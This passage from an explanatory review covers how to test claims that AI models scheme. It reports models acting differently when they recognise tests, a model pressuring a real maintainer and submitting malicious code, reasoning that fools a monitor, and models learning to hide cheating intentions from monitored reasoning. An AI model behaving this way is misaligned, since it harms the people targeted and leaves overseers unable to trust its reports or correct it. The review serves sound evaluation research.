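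Anthropic has tried to measure test recognition from models' internal activity as well as from their writing. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a newer model, it found signs that test recognition had influenced a substantive choice, up from 32% for Opus 5. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Researchers could estimate the effect by suppressing the internal signs of recognition and rerunning the tests, much as Mini and colleagues removed the effect of the cheese from a maze agent's activity.

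Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's output includes a claim to be in a simulation. Mythos 5's output included the same claim when its target was a real person, so the claim doesn't guarantee that a model would behave better outside a simulation.

### When the stated reasons change

Unlike animals and neuron cultures, language models write long explanations of their behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on these explanations and say they could not have understood the incident without them. They also point out that the explanations come from the system under investigation and are hard to verify. In their replays, the model's answers about the maintainer changed after a few edits while its behaviour stayed the same.

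Training can also make a model's stated reasons diverge from its behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues discuss research in which models whose written reasoning was monitored to prevent cheating seemed to learn not to reveal their intentions in it. Anyone who judged such models by their written reasoning alone could miss some of the cheating.

This can happen without deliberate concealment, though it might look deliberate. If training penalises passages that mention cheating, such passages become rarer whether or not the model aims to hide anything. Terrace offered the same kind of simpler explanation for Nim's signs. Either way, the developer's immediate problem is that the written reasoning has become a worse guide to what the model does.

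Reasons that sound sincere can also mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring software would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in the company's own incident, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified.

### Testing agents as we test animals

In *Position*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue that researchers should study AI agents as behavioural scientists study animals, by systematically changing their surroundings and watching what they do. They start from the problem seen in CoinRun, where different strategies earned the same score. One coding agent may pass its tests by fixing the bug, while another passes them by writing in special cases. The two zeros for GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 may be another example.

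They also give a formal definition. Let M be an agent's score, and φ the property we care about, such as its strategy. If agents A and B have the same M but different φ, the score can't reveal the property. A behavioural test adds a measurement, also called B, chosen so that

φ(A) ≠ φ(B) implies B(A) ≠ B(B).

The definition requires that agents that differ in the property give different results. This is useful but incomplete. A complete record of what an agent would do in every situation would satisfy the definition for any difference in behaviour, without telling us which agent was scheming. Researchers still need a theory that connects particular results with particular properties, which Summerfield and colleagues find missing from studies of scheming. The goal-directedness scores for language models have the same problem.

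Cherep and colleagues describe software that sits between a shopping agent and a website and makes controlled changes to prices, ratings and other details. Because only the chosen detail changes, it must be the cause of any consistent difference in what the agent buys. The agents were far more sensitive than people to all of these details. A developer could use the same method to find out which facts make an agent stop before it does something harmful.

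Reliably testing which facts change a model's attack rate would take many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one fact lowers the rate from 60% to 40%, using the usual 5% significance threshold, researchers need about 95 runs with the fact and 95 without it. The same 190 or so runs can test 16 facts if researchers include each fact at random in half of them, as long as the facts don't strongly affect one another's influence. This avoids having to test all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations. If none of the 16 facts had any effect, the tests would still produce about 0.8 false positives on average, so researchers need fresh runs to confirm any apparent effect. Rare behaviour takes more runs to detect. If a model attacks in 0.3% of runs, researchers need about 1,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack.

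Testing claims that a model schemes also requires access to the model and to details of its training. Järviniemi and colleagues could read the models' full chains of thought and switch off the cyber safeguards, which most outside researchers cannot do. They say they still lacked the information about training they needed to explain the behaviour with confidence.

Realism may be the hardest requirement. AISI no longer allows internet access as standard in its cyber tests, so later experiments have to rely on simulations, which some models detect. GPT-6 Astra's output described the results of its commands as fabricated in 89% of its runs in the 100 scenarios, and the team left it out of the replays because it was too aware of being in a simulation. Stopping each replay at the model's next action, before a simulator has to invent a result, would partly solve this. Everything the model read would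 then come from a genuine record, apart from the edited facts. Such a test could show whether the model submits the malicious code, but not whether it would go on to pressure the maintainer.
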